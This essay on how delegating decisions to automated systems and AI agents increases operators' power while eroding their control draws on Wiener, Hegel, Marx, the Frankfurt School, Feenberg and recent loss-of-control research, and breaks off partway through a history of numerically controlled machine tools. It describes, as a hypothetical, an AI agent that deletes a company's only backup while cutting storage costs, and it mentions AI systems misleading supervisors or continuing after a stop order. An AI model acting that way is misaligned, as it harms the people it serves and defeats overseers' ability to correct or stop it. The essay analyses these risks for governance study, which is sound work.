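# Delegating control to autonomous technology: how operators gain power and lose control

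## The argument: more power, less control

Delegating control to a technical system means letting it decide or act without a person approving each case. A thermostat that runs a boiler is a small example. Larger ones are share-trading programs and AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps). People delegate because it lets them do more than they could by hand. Philosophers of technology have argued for most of a century about what people give up in exchange, and AI governance researchers now argue about it too.

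One fear in that debate is that the system will work and its owners will use it to dominate everyone else. The other is that the owners will be unable to direct or stop it. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, treats these as separate traditions with perhaps incompatible audiences: engineers who ask whether a machine will escape its designer's control, and social critics who ask who the designer is and who benefits. That seems fair as history, but the two fears may have a common cause.

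1. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys a system and acts through it, can make only so many decisions in a day. Delegation lifts that limit, so the operator can act on more of the world.
2. Delegation lifts the limit by removing human decisions. If a person had to approve every action, the system could go no faster than the person.
3. Those decisions were also the operator's means of control. Each one was an occasion to notice a mistake, refuse, change course or stop.
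4. So the operator gains power and loses control by the same act, unless something else does the work that the removed decisions did.

Step 1 is nearly a truism. Step 2 is true of delegation but not of machinery in general. *The Tragedy of the Master* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) describes a surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot, which extends the surgeon's reach while the surgeon still largely controls the action. The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the most doubtful step. A tired clerk who stamps every form has little control, so an office that replaces the clerk with software loses little. Nearly all the practical disagreement is about the "unless" condition in step 4.

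### Power, control and two kinds of autonomy

In this argument, power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes that other people resist. Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop a system so that it serves one's goals. An operator has a great deal of power while the system does roughly what they want, even if nobody could correct it should it go wrong. Power and control are easily confused because an operator whose system has escaped their control entirely has no power through it either.

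Delegation means letting a system decide or act without a person approving every case. It comes in degrees. An official may approve every tenth case, only the cases the software marks as doubtful, or none. Concentration of power is a shift of power from many people to a few.

Loss of control is a state in which the operators, or people in general, can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites two official definitions, which differ on how severe the loss must be. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, systems must operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". If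 an office lost control of a system for only an afternoon, that could meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

The same survey separates active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The four steps describe passive loss, and none of them requires the machine to resist or even to malfunction. Barrett and colleagues borrow their method from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where a standard lesson is that a system can gradually become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

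"Autonomous" also has two senses, which are often confused. In the everyday sense, a machine is autonomous if it acts unaided. In the work of the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner, autonomous technology is technology that develops and operates as if no one governed it. A city built around the car is autonomous only in this second sense, because every car has a driver but no driver, and probably no mayor, can decide that the city will do without cars. Elkus reports Winner's related point that once a technology's design has settled, its consequences are only loosely connected to the people who first shaped it. The four steps require only machines that act unaided. The second sense applies once many operators have delegated control and none of them can easily go back.

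### Wiener held both halves

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns, and he later refused military work. He had both fears, though people tend to cite him for only one of them.

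Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, discussed the fear of the owners through an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and opinion and compute the most probable course of events, much as a gun predictor computes where an aircraft will be. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer all the other players a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle thought that only two conditions could make such an arrangement stable, and both leave power with a few. Either a skilled player exploits the ignorance of the mass of players, or the players have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few people with arbitrary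 privileges.

Wiener replied in the revised edition of 1954 that the real danger of the governing machine was that a person or a bloc of people might use such machines "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". (His "control" here is control over people, which is power in the sense defined above.) He did not fear that the machine might achieve autonomous control over humanity, because it was far too crude for that. People cite his reply for a less specific point than the one he made. He had already expressed the same concern in 1947, when he called it "a very slight hope" that the benefits of the new field would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. Herbert Marcuse and other critics in the Frankfurt School later developed the half of the argument about power.

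Wiener did not rule out danger from the machine itself, though the passage alone suggests he feared only its owner. He wrote that the machine's weakness "saves us so far" from its domination, and a few pages later he warned that a machine able to learn would "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". He saw the same risk in handing decisions to bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs, which he regarded as machines of flesh and blood. One objection is that if delegating to a bureaucracy is the same thing, people have lived with the problem for centuries, and it is not obvious what a computer adds.

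Wiener later attributed the loss of control to machines' speed and their ability to learn. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the common assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they made. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, chose the move with the highest total, and periodically reviewed its past games to find weights that would have fitted the won games better. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. Wiener returned to the question of how a made thing can outplay its maker in his 1964 book, *God & Golem, Inc.* Elkus lists three requirements, none of which calls for anything like a human mind: known legal moves, an unambiguous score, and a player that adjusts its moves to score higher.

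The argument continues that people can in principle understand any machine they build, but may take longer to understand it than it takes to act, so their criticism may come too late. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brake works. Wiener compared two disorders of movement. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls because they get no report of where their limbs are. An operator can be in the second position, with a working off switch but no way to know in time that it should be used. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine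 is the purpose which we really desire".

In the same article, Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have run the affairs of their less intelligent Roman masters. As an argument about machines, this is weaker than the argument from speed because it assumes that a more intelligent machine will have purposes of its own. The checkers program became skilled but still only played checkers. Wiener partly answered this objection in the earlier book, where he said that a learning chess machine may turn without notice into a machine that does something else if its designer does not build in the rules as fixed constraints. But that is a point about careless design, and it does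 not show that intelligence itself makes a machine disobedient.

His opinion had changed in any case. In 1954 he advised readers not to take the novelist Samuel Butler's idea of machines conquering mankind too seriously, but in 1960 he wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer.

Neither the passage on the governing machine nor the 1960 article derives one fear from the other. The bottle factory comes closest, since the automation that was supposed to enrich the owner also ruins him. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener calls power and control "inextricably intertwined" but does not demonstrate it. The Marginalian (2019) quotes another line from the same book, where he tells readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. He assumes that masters who rest while their slaves work will come to regret it, a conclusion for which there is an older argument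 that does not involve machines.

### The lord and the bondsman

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes two people who each want the other to recognise them as a free being. They fight until one gives in for fear of death and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes the lord. The lord wins the recognition he fought for, but it comes from someone he regards as a tool, so it is worth little to him. The bondsman also does all the work on things, so the lord deals with them only as finished goods to consume. Through this work, the bondsman learns to hold back his own desires and sees his own skill in what he makes. The lord ends up depending on the bondsman, who has gained a kind of independence that the lord lacks.

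The lord's dependence carries over to automation, and so does his ignorance of how the things he uses are made. The part about recognition does not obviously carry over, because an industrial robot recognises nobody and no one supposes that it discovers itself through its work.

Coeckelbergh argues that people remain masters of their technology, but "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones. He considers this the main problem, rather than the enslavement by robots that many others have warned about. Masters are vulnerable because they depend on the technology, and alienated because they merely supervise an automatic process instead of working on the world directly. He makes an exception for masters who repair the machine, because repair takes know-how that supervision does not.

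That exception matters for step 3. A human decision is a means of control only if the person making it can tell a good decision from a bad one, and people keep that ability by practising it. So operators can lose control twice, first when they delegate a decision and again later when they have forgotten how to make it. Step 4 leaves out this second loss, which builds up unnoticed and makes the decision harder to take back.

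Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument, including the habit of thinking in terms of masters and slaves and what it assumes about the relation between people and technology. He also notes that "master and servant" may translate Hegel's *Herr* and *Knecht* better. He still finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to relations among people, such as who holds power and who loses a job. His doubts seem right, and they can be taken further. Hegel's story has two characters, but automation usually involves at least three parties: the operator, the system, and the people on whom the operator acts through it. "We remain masters" leaves out the third party, since someone whose benefit claim a computer has refused is not a master, even a dependent one.

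### What control consists of

So far this report has treated control as a single thing that an operator has or lacks. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) break it into parts. They complain, with some justification, that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. They define a person or organisation as being in control if it can choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and can then achieve them reliably. They argue that this requires four things.

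The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when they stop making sense. The second is a working control loop, which repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and reads again. The third is what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in the environment. A heating system lacks it if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat takes a reading only once a year. The fourth is alignment between the goals of the whole and the goals of its parts. For example, a delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, even if they don't care about its market share.

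Wiener's examples fit these headings. The ataxic patient has a fault in sensing, the late driver has a fault in the timing of intervention, and the bottle factory pursues a goal that no longer matches its owner's, which the owner notices six months too late. Delegation is also hard to do safely because, as Chin and colleagues point out, variety and alignment usually conflict. A driver with wide discretion can find a way around a closed road, but can also spend the afternoon on something the company would not approve of. Tight rules prevent that but leave the driver stuck at the roadblock. An operator who wants a system that can handle surprises therefore has to leave some decisions to it.

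The same paper contains the best objection to the four steps, which is that delegation often increases control if control means setting and achieving goals. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people may have to give up control at a lower level to keep control of what matters at a higher one. A shepherd who lets a dog steer the sheep controls the flock far better than one who tries to steer each sheep himself. Similarly, the delivery company gets its parcels delivered without steering the vehicles.

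This dispute is partly about words, because a definition of control that includes getting what one wants already counts power as control. But it is also partly substantive, and it shows that step 4 does not always hold. An operator can lose control of a single case and still control the policy. Whether the operator keeps control of the policy depends on whether failures at lower levels spread upward before anyone notices. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who refuses to change route in heavy traffic, misses the flight, and so loses the whole holiday. A shepherd avoids this kind of loss because he can see the flock.

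On their account, an operator can lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it, contrary to the common view that control passes from people to machines. Courts swamped with fake AI-made evidence, for example, can lose control of their proceedings without an AI system taking charge of them. Power over other people is different, since one person's gain is much more often another's loss.

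Managers can also lose control of decisions they still formally make. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this to companies that use commercial language models for advice. If the model draws up the options and frames the trade-offs, it can hold the real authority even though a manager approves the decision. Park adds that the vendor has trained the model toward certain values, and that the company can adjust its prompts and workflows but cannot undo that training. Managers are therefore responsible for decisions whose limits the vendor has set.

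Park offers a way to measure those limits. Suppose that under neutral wording a model recommends one of two options with probability $p_0$, where $p_0$ is at least one half. To tip it toward the other option, the company's instructions must shift its behaviour by at least $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln[4p_0(1-p_0)]$, measured in nats, a unit of information. This is about 0.51 when the model favours its option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the vendor's training allows only a smaller shift, no prompt will reverse the recommendation. Park tested an open model on 20 two-way business decisions before and after its alignment training, and found that the training made it substantially less able to change its recommendation, even under legitimate pressure from the context. Leading commercial models were at least comparably rigid, though Park notes that the evidence on those is indirect because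 outsiders cannot see them before alignment training. Some of the rigidity is also there for safety.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how the argument works and where it is too simple. Suppose that 20 officials review and decide 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day, spending just under ten minutes on each. Their office then installs a system that decides 100,000 cases a day, and the same 20 people, working at the same pace, review 1,000 of them. Output has risen a hundredfold, but the share of decisions that a person reviews has fallen from 100% to 1%.

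The office could restore full review by hiring another 1,980 officials, but that would defeat the purpose of automating. It could instead have the existing 20 sign off every case, which would give them just under six seconds for each. They would then have full formal authority over the decisions but almost no real authority.

But the 1% figure overstates the loss of control, because the officials can choose which cases to review. If they draw the 1,000 at random and 5% of all decisions are wrong, they will find about 50 errors and can infer that the true rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is enough to show that a rule needs changing, and a changed rule applies to all 100,000 cases the next morning. When twenty officials decided the cases, each with their own habits of judgement, there was no comparable way to change all the decisions at once. This is the shepherd's kind of control, which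 the simple version of the argument leaves out.

Sampling does much less to protect the people whose cases are decided. Of 5,000 wrong decisions a day, the officials correct 50, and the other 4,950 stand until somebody complains. Rare faults are even harder to catch. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 will wrong ten people a day, and the day's sample has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The officials could review the cases the system marks as uncertain instead of random ones, which helps if most of the errors are among them.

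They can also switch the system off, but doing so creates a larger backlog once people rely on its speed. When the officials did the work by hand, a day's stoppage left 1,000 cases waiting. Once everyone expects 100,000 decisions a day, a day's stoppage leaves a backlog that would take the 20 officials 100 working days to clear, even if the office still employed them all and no new cases came in.

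## From Marx to Feenberg: control held by a few

A technology that seems to run itself still has an owner, and somebody decided what it was for. Ellul and Winner described technology that develops as if no one governed it. Other critics, from Karl Marx through the Frankfurt School to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, suspect that a few people govern it and that everyone else mistakes their decisions for technical necessity. (The Frankfurt School was a group of German philosophers and social scientists around the Institute of Social Research, whose leading members fled the Nazis to the United States.) These critics agree that machines give a few people power over many, but they disagree about whether the few can control the machines. Some of them come close to Wiener's view on that question.

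### The factory as an automaton

A person can work only as many tools at once as hands and feet allow. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx recalls that German workshops once tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once and found it too difficult. The spinning jenny worked 12 to 18 spindles from the start. For Marx, the industrial revolution began when machines like this took over the tool from the worker's hand, and the new steam engines followed because these machines needed them.

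Marx then asks who is in charge of the mechanism, and finds two incompatible answers in Andrew Ure, a Scottish champion of the factory system. Ure describes the factory as many workers who skilfully tend "a system of productive machines", but also as "a vast automaton" whose mechanical and human organs all obey one self-regulating force. The workers are in charge in the first description, and the automaton is in the second. Marx says that the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital. So the machine seems to rule the workers because of who owns it.

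The factory owner has power over workers because they are replaceable. Production in a craft workshop stops if the skilled worker walks out, but in a factory the skill is in the machine, which also sets the pace, so the owner can replace workers without interrupting production. Marx's best evidence is the relay system of 1848 to 1850, when manufacturers moved workers in and out while the machinery kept running. He writes that in the factory the machine "makes use of" the worker, but he attributes the resulting power to the "master". He distinguishes a small class of engineers and mechanics who maintain and repair the machines. Coeckelbergh made an exception for masters who repair their own technology, but in Marx's factory employees do the repairs.

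Owners sometimes bought machines for this purpose. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told an official commission on trade unions that he had introduced self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. He cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Ure wrote that the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that did much of the skilled spinner's work, was "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx thought that the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts could fill a whole history. It is hard to prove that this was their only purpose, because a machine that halves the workforce also cuts costs, and Nasmyth would have had a reason to buy it even without a strike.

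Marx's cotton figures are similarly ambiguous. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of cotton factories in the United Kingdom fell from 2,887 to 2,549 and the number of workers fell by about 50,000, while the number of spindles rose by about 1.6 million. Spindles per worker rose from about 67 to about 80. Marx concludes that fewer capitalists now held more productive machinery. But the American Civil War had cut off much of the industry's raw cotton in those years, so some of the mills probably closed for lack of cotton.

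Marx's history of the ribbon loom, which let an untrained boy do the work of many weavers, suggests that governments could hold back a machine for a while. The town council of Leiden prohibited the loom after weavers rioted, the Hamburg senate had one burnt in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765, eighty years after the edict, though the loom was eventually adopted.

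A mill owner had less freedom than a government. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg reads Marx as treating the capitalist as an agent of structures that no one designed. Competitors forced owners to cut costs and workers resisted, so an owner had to respond to both or go out of business, whatever his motives. He could stop his own machinery but not the mechanisation of the cotton trade. On this account, mechanisation was close to autonomous technology in Ellul and Winner's sense, since no owner governed it.

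### Odysseus at the mast

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the Frankfurt School, wrote most of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) in exile during the Second World War. They wanted to explain why modern societies, which had the means to end poverty, were sinking into barbarism. They agree with Marx that rising productivity gives the groups who control the technical apparatus "a disproportionate advantage over the rest of the population". In the opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they add that the rulers also lose something.

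The essay summarizes the exchange of power for control in one line: people increase their power by accepting "estrangement from that over which it is exerted". Horkheimer and Adorno compare the scientific mind with a dictator, who knows people only to the extent that he can manipulate them. The comparison is about information as much as morals, because an operator who knows only what is useful for giving orders will miss much about the system.

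Their main illustration comes from Homer. Odysseus must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax so that they cannot hear the song, orders them to row hard, and has them tie him to the mast. He hears the song but cannot act on it, and when he signals with his head for them to untie him, they leave him bound.

Horkheimer and Adorno see Odysseus as a landowner who has others work for him. They measure power by delegation, so the mightiest person is "the one who can be represented in the most functions", meaning that others act in his place. But an owner who is represented at work gives up taking part in it and "finally even control over it". They quote Hegel on the lord and the bondsman and conclude, "The servant is subjugated in body and soul, the master regresses." By regression they partly mean the loss of skill that step 4 left out.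 The great become stupid, they say, as soon as they face any task other than manipulating the small.

Odysseus is an awkward example, though, because he gets what he wants. He knew he would later give a bad order, and he arranged for the crew to ignore it. He resembles the shepherd who lets the dog steer the sheep. But he gave up the ability to correct his own plan. If he had seen a rock ahead and tried to warn the crew, they would have taken his signals for the effect of the song and kept rowing, because they could not tell a good order from a bad one.

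Horkheimer and Adorno are being hopeful when they write that "the instrument is becoming autonomous", though the phrase sounds like a warning about runaway machines. They argue that rulers who want to control everyone through language, law, weapons and machines must let everyone learn to use them, and so cannot keep them entirely to themselves. This loss of control helps the people they rule. How far this is true depends on the instrument. Anyone who learns a language can use it against the people who taught it, but a worker who learns to run a power station still does not own one.

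The essay gives two answers to the question of who rules. In the first, the rulers "do not believe in objective necessity", even when they appeal to it, and only their subjects accept the course of development as unavoidable, which makes necessity a pretext. But Horkheimer and Adorno also say that the conscious decisions of company chairmen are as compulsive in their results as the blindest price mechanism, and that the industrialists' freedom is an illusion. Perhaps both are true, since a chairman can know that he has a choice and also know which choice would lose him his position. But Horkheimer and Adorno offer little evidence for either claim beyond their reading of Homer, philosophy and the fascism of their time. They say that no system of domination has ever escaped the master's regression, but they don't look for one that did.

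### Administrators inside the machinery

Herbert Marcuse, another exile from the same school, studied large organisations more directly. Marcuse (1941) argued that new standards of rationality and individuality were "determining factors in the development of machinery", not just an effect of machines on their users. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) asked what had become of the factory master in the age of the big corporation.

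Marcuse wrote that "domination is transfigured into administration." He argued that owners and bosses had become officials of a corporate machine, and that a worker who was angry about a decision could no longer find the person who had made it. He called this the "technological veil", which hides continuing inequality by making it look like the outcome of a rational procedure. If a computer refuses someone's benefit claim and the clerk can say only that the system decided, the claimant is in the same position as that worker.

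Automation also removes people who could once have stopped the work. According to Marcuse, a skilled trade was a form of servitude, but it gave workers the power to halt a process that threatened them. They lose that power when their machine becomes one part of a larger system. The ability to stop the system can therefore begin to disappear on the shop floor, long before the people at the top need it.

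Marcuse says that even the organisers and administrators become "increasingly dependent on the machinery which they organize and administer". In Hegel's story, the bondsman gained from the lord's dependence on him. Marcuse thinks that this no longer happens, and that there is only "a vicious circle which encloses both the Master and the Servant".

Marcuse then asks whether the technicians rule or whether others rule through them, and he never quite settles it. His evidence is the American arms race. He quotes a complaint that the crucial decisions had passed from government officials to technicians, planners and scientists employed by arms companies, whose job was to dream up new weapons and persuade the military to buy them. The military depended on the same companies to tell it what weapons it needed, what they would cost and how long they would take to build. In Aghion and Tirole's terms,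 the generals had formal authority and the contractors had much of the real authority. Marcuse describes a dependence on machinery, but in his best example the generals lost control to their suppliers, who had interests of their own.

Marcuse also denies that a change of owner would be enough. He observes that Soviet workers had no more control over production than Western ones, although no private capitalist employed them. Nationalising a plant does not by itself change how its work is organised. He did not think this lack of control had to be permanent, since full automation could in principle free most of people's time.

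At the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France, workers' representatives went through the company accounts as carefully as conscientious shareholders. Management was pleased when the unions postponed wage claims to allow for new investment, but uneasy when the same representatives disputed the cost figures and made their own economic proposals. Marcuse cites the refinery to show how thoroughly the company had integrated its workers. The case also shows managers defending their freedom to decide, the subject Feenberg took up.

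### How one design choice protects the next

Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, asks why capitalist and communist countries ended up with the same kind of hierarchy at work. This is puzzling if societies can choose among technological designs and engineers mostly choose by evidence and efficiency. His answer is that Soviet planners imported Western machines and management methods instead of developing their own technology, and the hierarchy came with them. Western owners had designed that machinery to cheapen and pace the work of people who had no stake in the firm, and it had the same effect in state factories.

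Such designs protect what Feenberg calls operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Managers have this freedom because a company's main obligation is financial. Shareholders and boards leave them alone as long as the firm meets its targets, and workers and neighbours have no formal say. Feenberg contrasts this control from above with control from below, where the members of an organisation choose their co-ordinators. There is also collegial control, where skilled professionals keep much of their independence and have a right to be heard. Schools used to work this way. Once governments began to judge schools by test scores and rankings, administrators could use these measures to direct teachers, without relying on the teachers' own judgement of how students were doing.

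Feenberg claims that technical choices reproduce this freedom. Spelled out, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Managers have several workable designs to choose from.
2. They compare them by cost, but count only the costs that the firm has to pay. A design that needs other people's consent looks like a source of delay.
3. The design they pick reduces what those other people know or can obstruct.
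4. At the next choice, the alternatives that rely on other people's knowledge have become more expensive, because the knowledge has gone.
5. Engineers come to treat the surviving design as normal practice, and nobody remembers that there was a choice.

An example with invented figures shows how a social choice can end up looking like a technical fact. A delivery company can buy a route planner that drivers may overrule or one that lets head office fix every route. Either way, a parcel costs £5.00 to deliver. The managers choose fixed routes because they can then change shifts or replace drivers without asking anyone. Ten years later, they must choose between a new planner that relies on drivers' local knowledge, at £4.80 a parcel, and the latest version with fixed routes, at £4.90. But the drivers no longer know their districts, and teaching them would add 30p a parcel, bringing the first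 option to £5.10. The finance department correctly reports that fixed routes are cheaper. If the company had let drivers overrule the planner from the start, they would still know their districts, and the planner that relies on their knowledge would be cheaper.

Feenberg thinks that appeals to the ethics of designers are misplaced, because nobody in this story has lied or miscalculated. He writes that from the position of those in control, only "a limited number of rational technical solutions will appear viable". The excluded solutions might suit the workers better, and might have been viable if the workers had been in control.

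So far, this is ordinary lock-in, in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt. It happens with keyboards and railway gauges, where no one's power over others is at stake. Feenberg needs the stronger claim that the choices consistently tend to keep managers free. He points to the internet, where a few large companies came to dominate and then developed designs that harvest personal data and reinforce their position. He also points to polluting factories, whose neighbours would probably have chosen a different process if the firm had consulted them. These examples support his claim, but he chose them for that reason. A fair test would also have to count the tools managers bought that gave their staff more discretion. The history of numerically controlled machine tools allows a closer test.

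The concept of operational autonomy has a more basic gap, which matters for AI. It covers managers' freedom from other people, but not their ability to correct or stop the system they have installed. Gaining that freedom can even weaken this ability, because the people whom a design excludes are often the ones who would have noticed a fault. A driver who knows the district sees at once that the planner is sending vans over a closed bridge. Once head office no longer depends on such drivers, it learns about the bridge from complaints. Feenberg does acknowledge that unintended consequences can harm the people who caused them, and gives pollution as his example, but he treats as a side issue what may be half of the problem.

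Feenberg's earlier book, *Questioning Technology*, compares technology with the market. People once regarded the economy as a quasi-natural system with laws as rigid as the movements of the planets, and only later understood that they had made it themselves. He expects people to reach the same understanding of machines. The comparison is good but less encouraging than he intends, because governments still struggle to stop a crash once it has started, even though people now know that they make markets.

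### Two questions and four positions

A table that goes back to *Questioning Technology* sorts these views by whether people can control technology and whether technology carries values of its own or serves any purpose equally well.

| | It carries no values | It carries values |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control it** | **Instrumentalism.** Technology is a neutral tool, and the user is responsible. Closest: Wiener in 1954, on the governing machine. | **Critical theory.** Designs favour those who control them, and people could design them otherwise. Closest: Feenberg, and Marx for the most part. |
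| **People cannot control it** | **Determinism.** Technology advances by its own logic of efficiency, and societies adapt. Closest: the official Soviet Marxism that Marcuse quotes. | **Substantivism.** Technology imposes a way of life that nobody chose. Closest: Horkheimer and Adorno in their darker passages. |

In a city built around the car, an instrumentalist says the mayor can close the roads if the voters want it. A determinist says cars are efficient and would have spread under any mayor. A substantivist says people in such a city have come to measure distance, work and friendship by the car, so that they can hardly want anything else. A critical theorist asks who planned the roads, who sold the cars, and how people without one get to work.

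Most of these writers fit more than one cell. Marx belongs with the critical theorists when he says that owners commissioned machines as weapons against strikes, since a weapon is hardly neutral. But he also praises workers for learning to attack the way capital used machinery instead of the machinery itself, and that advice makes most sense if the same machines would serve other owners well. Marcuse sounds like a critical theorist when he says that a veil conceals inequality, which implies that somebody is behind the veil, but he sounds like a substantivist when he says that masters and servants are in the same vicious circle.

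### Does AI only look uncontrolled?

In *Beyond control* (2025), the philosophers Inês Hipólito and Paul Podosky apply the table to AI and defend the critical position. They present the framework as novel, though it is very close to Feenberg's. They argue that sensational talk of AI as an entity beyond human control distracts people from the question of how to govern it. AI may seem out of control, they say, but this is because of social and cultural relations of power, and it does not show that AI is an independent entity with its own course. They accept that AI may raise legitimate existential concerns, but they think the danger comes from control by "entities whose motives may not align with public interest".

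When a company's recommendation system shows its users a lot of material that makes them angry, the users may feel that the algorithm is out of control. The company may be content, since angry users stay longer and see more advertisements. *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (2026), an essay in the same spirit, calls harms of this kind "system success" because the infrastructure "functions exactly as designed". People who treated such a system as out of control would look for a technical fix when they should be asking the company to change its goal.

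The explanation works less well when the system does something its owner did not want. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its data-storage bill, and the agent deletes the only backup of the customer records. Neither the company nor any other powerful party wanted that. A defender of Hipólito and Podosky could reply that the company chose to let the agent delete files without a person approving each deletion, because approval would have been slow. That is a fair reply, and it identifies who is responsible and why there was no safeguard, but it does not show that anyone was able to stop the agent when it deleted the backup.

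One problem with the word "controllable" is that it doesn't specify who has control. The customers could never control the agent, the company could until it pressed the button, and after that perhaps nobody could. A single yes or no for "AI" hides these differences, as well as the parts into which Chin and colleagues divide control. The company, for example, had chosen its goal freely but could not intervene in time. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner even though it was entirely his creation, so people who make a system that reflects their interests can't necessarily stop it.

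Hipólito and Podosky are right that owners' power can look like a machine's independence, but they generalise too far if they mean that it always does. Nobody can find out whether an AI system would mislead its supervisors or continue after an order to stop by studying the owner's motives, because the answer depends on how the system behaves. The older critics allowed more for this possibility. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that masters forfeit control of the work they delegate, and Marcuse thought that administrators come to depend on what they administer. Neither account supposes that the machine has a will. Their successors narrowed the question to who controls technology, and so dropped the part of the theory that applies to owners who lose control themselves.

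### What each position predicts

These positions are too general for one case to refute, but they lead to different expectations about whether the operators could have intervened and who bore the harm. Wiener's argument from speed doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells, so it needs its own row.

| Someone who holds this view | expects that the operators | and that the harm fell on |
|---|---|---|
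| Instrumentalist | could have intervened, and failed through error or bad intent | whoever was in the way, with no particular pattern |
| Determinist | could have stopped their own system, but a rival would have taken their place | people and firms that adapted late |
| Substantivist | could hardly imagine doing without the system, so never seriously tried | everyone, including the operators |
| Critical theorist | could have intervened, and had little reason to because others paid | people with no say in the design |
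| Wiener, on speed | wanted to intervene but understood the problem too late | the operators as well as others |

The column on harm is the weaker test. Operators usually have money, lawyers and insurance, so harm tends to fall on other people even when the operators were desperate to stop the system. If the operators themselves were ruined, that is stronger evidence that they had lost control, because a critical theorist would not expect them to let that happen.

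The operators' response once they knew something was wrong is better evidence. If they carried on while others were harmed, that favours the critical theorist. If they tried to stop the system and failed, that favours Wiener, unless they failed because they could no longer work without it, which favours Marcuse on dependence. If they stopped and a competitor promptly took up what they had abandoned, that gives the determinist some support.

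But operators have some influence over when they find out about problems. Feenberg's managers are free to decide without consulting the people affected, so they are also free not to ask how things are going. An operator who arranged not to hear earlier may still honestly report that the warning came too late to act on.

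## Numerically controlled machine tools: power over workers, dependence on their skill

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts metal to shape, such as a lathe or a milling machine. Machinists traditionally read the blueprint, decided the order of the cuts and set the speed of the tool. In the late 1940s, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, one of which would have kept the machinist central to the work. The choice between them is therefore a good test of Feenberg's claim that managers pick designs that protect their operational autonomy. In the fullest account, *Forces of Production* (first published in 1984), the American historian David Noble (2011) argues that managers and the US Air Force chose the method that took control away from machinists, but that factories continued to depend on machinists.

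### Recording a machinist or writing a program

In the first method, record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then made more copies by replaying the tape. Noble compares this to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance. In the second method, numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out every movement from the blueprint and put it on tape as numbers. This resembles the Jacquard loom of 1804, whose punched cards reproduced a pattern worked out on graph paper.

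Both methods were expected to reduce the need for skilled labour. Engineers at General Electric (GE) promoted record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because lower-paid workers could run the tapes those machinists recorded. But skilled machinists had to record a new tape for every new part, so the factory would always need some of them, and their union could claim the programming as its members' work. With numerical control, managers could give the programming to anyone they chose.

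GE demonstrated record-playback in 1947 at Schenectady, New York, where it had lost a bitter strike the year before. The system reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the copying machines then on sale. GE sold only one complete system.

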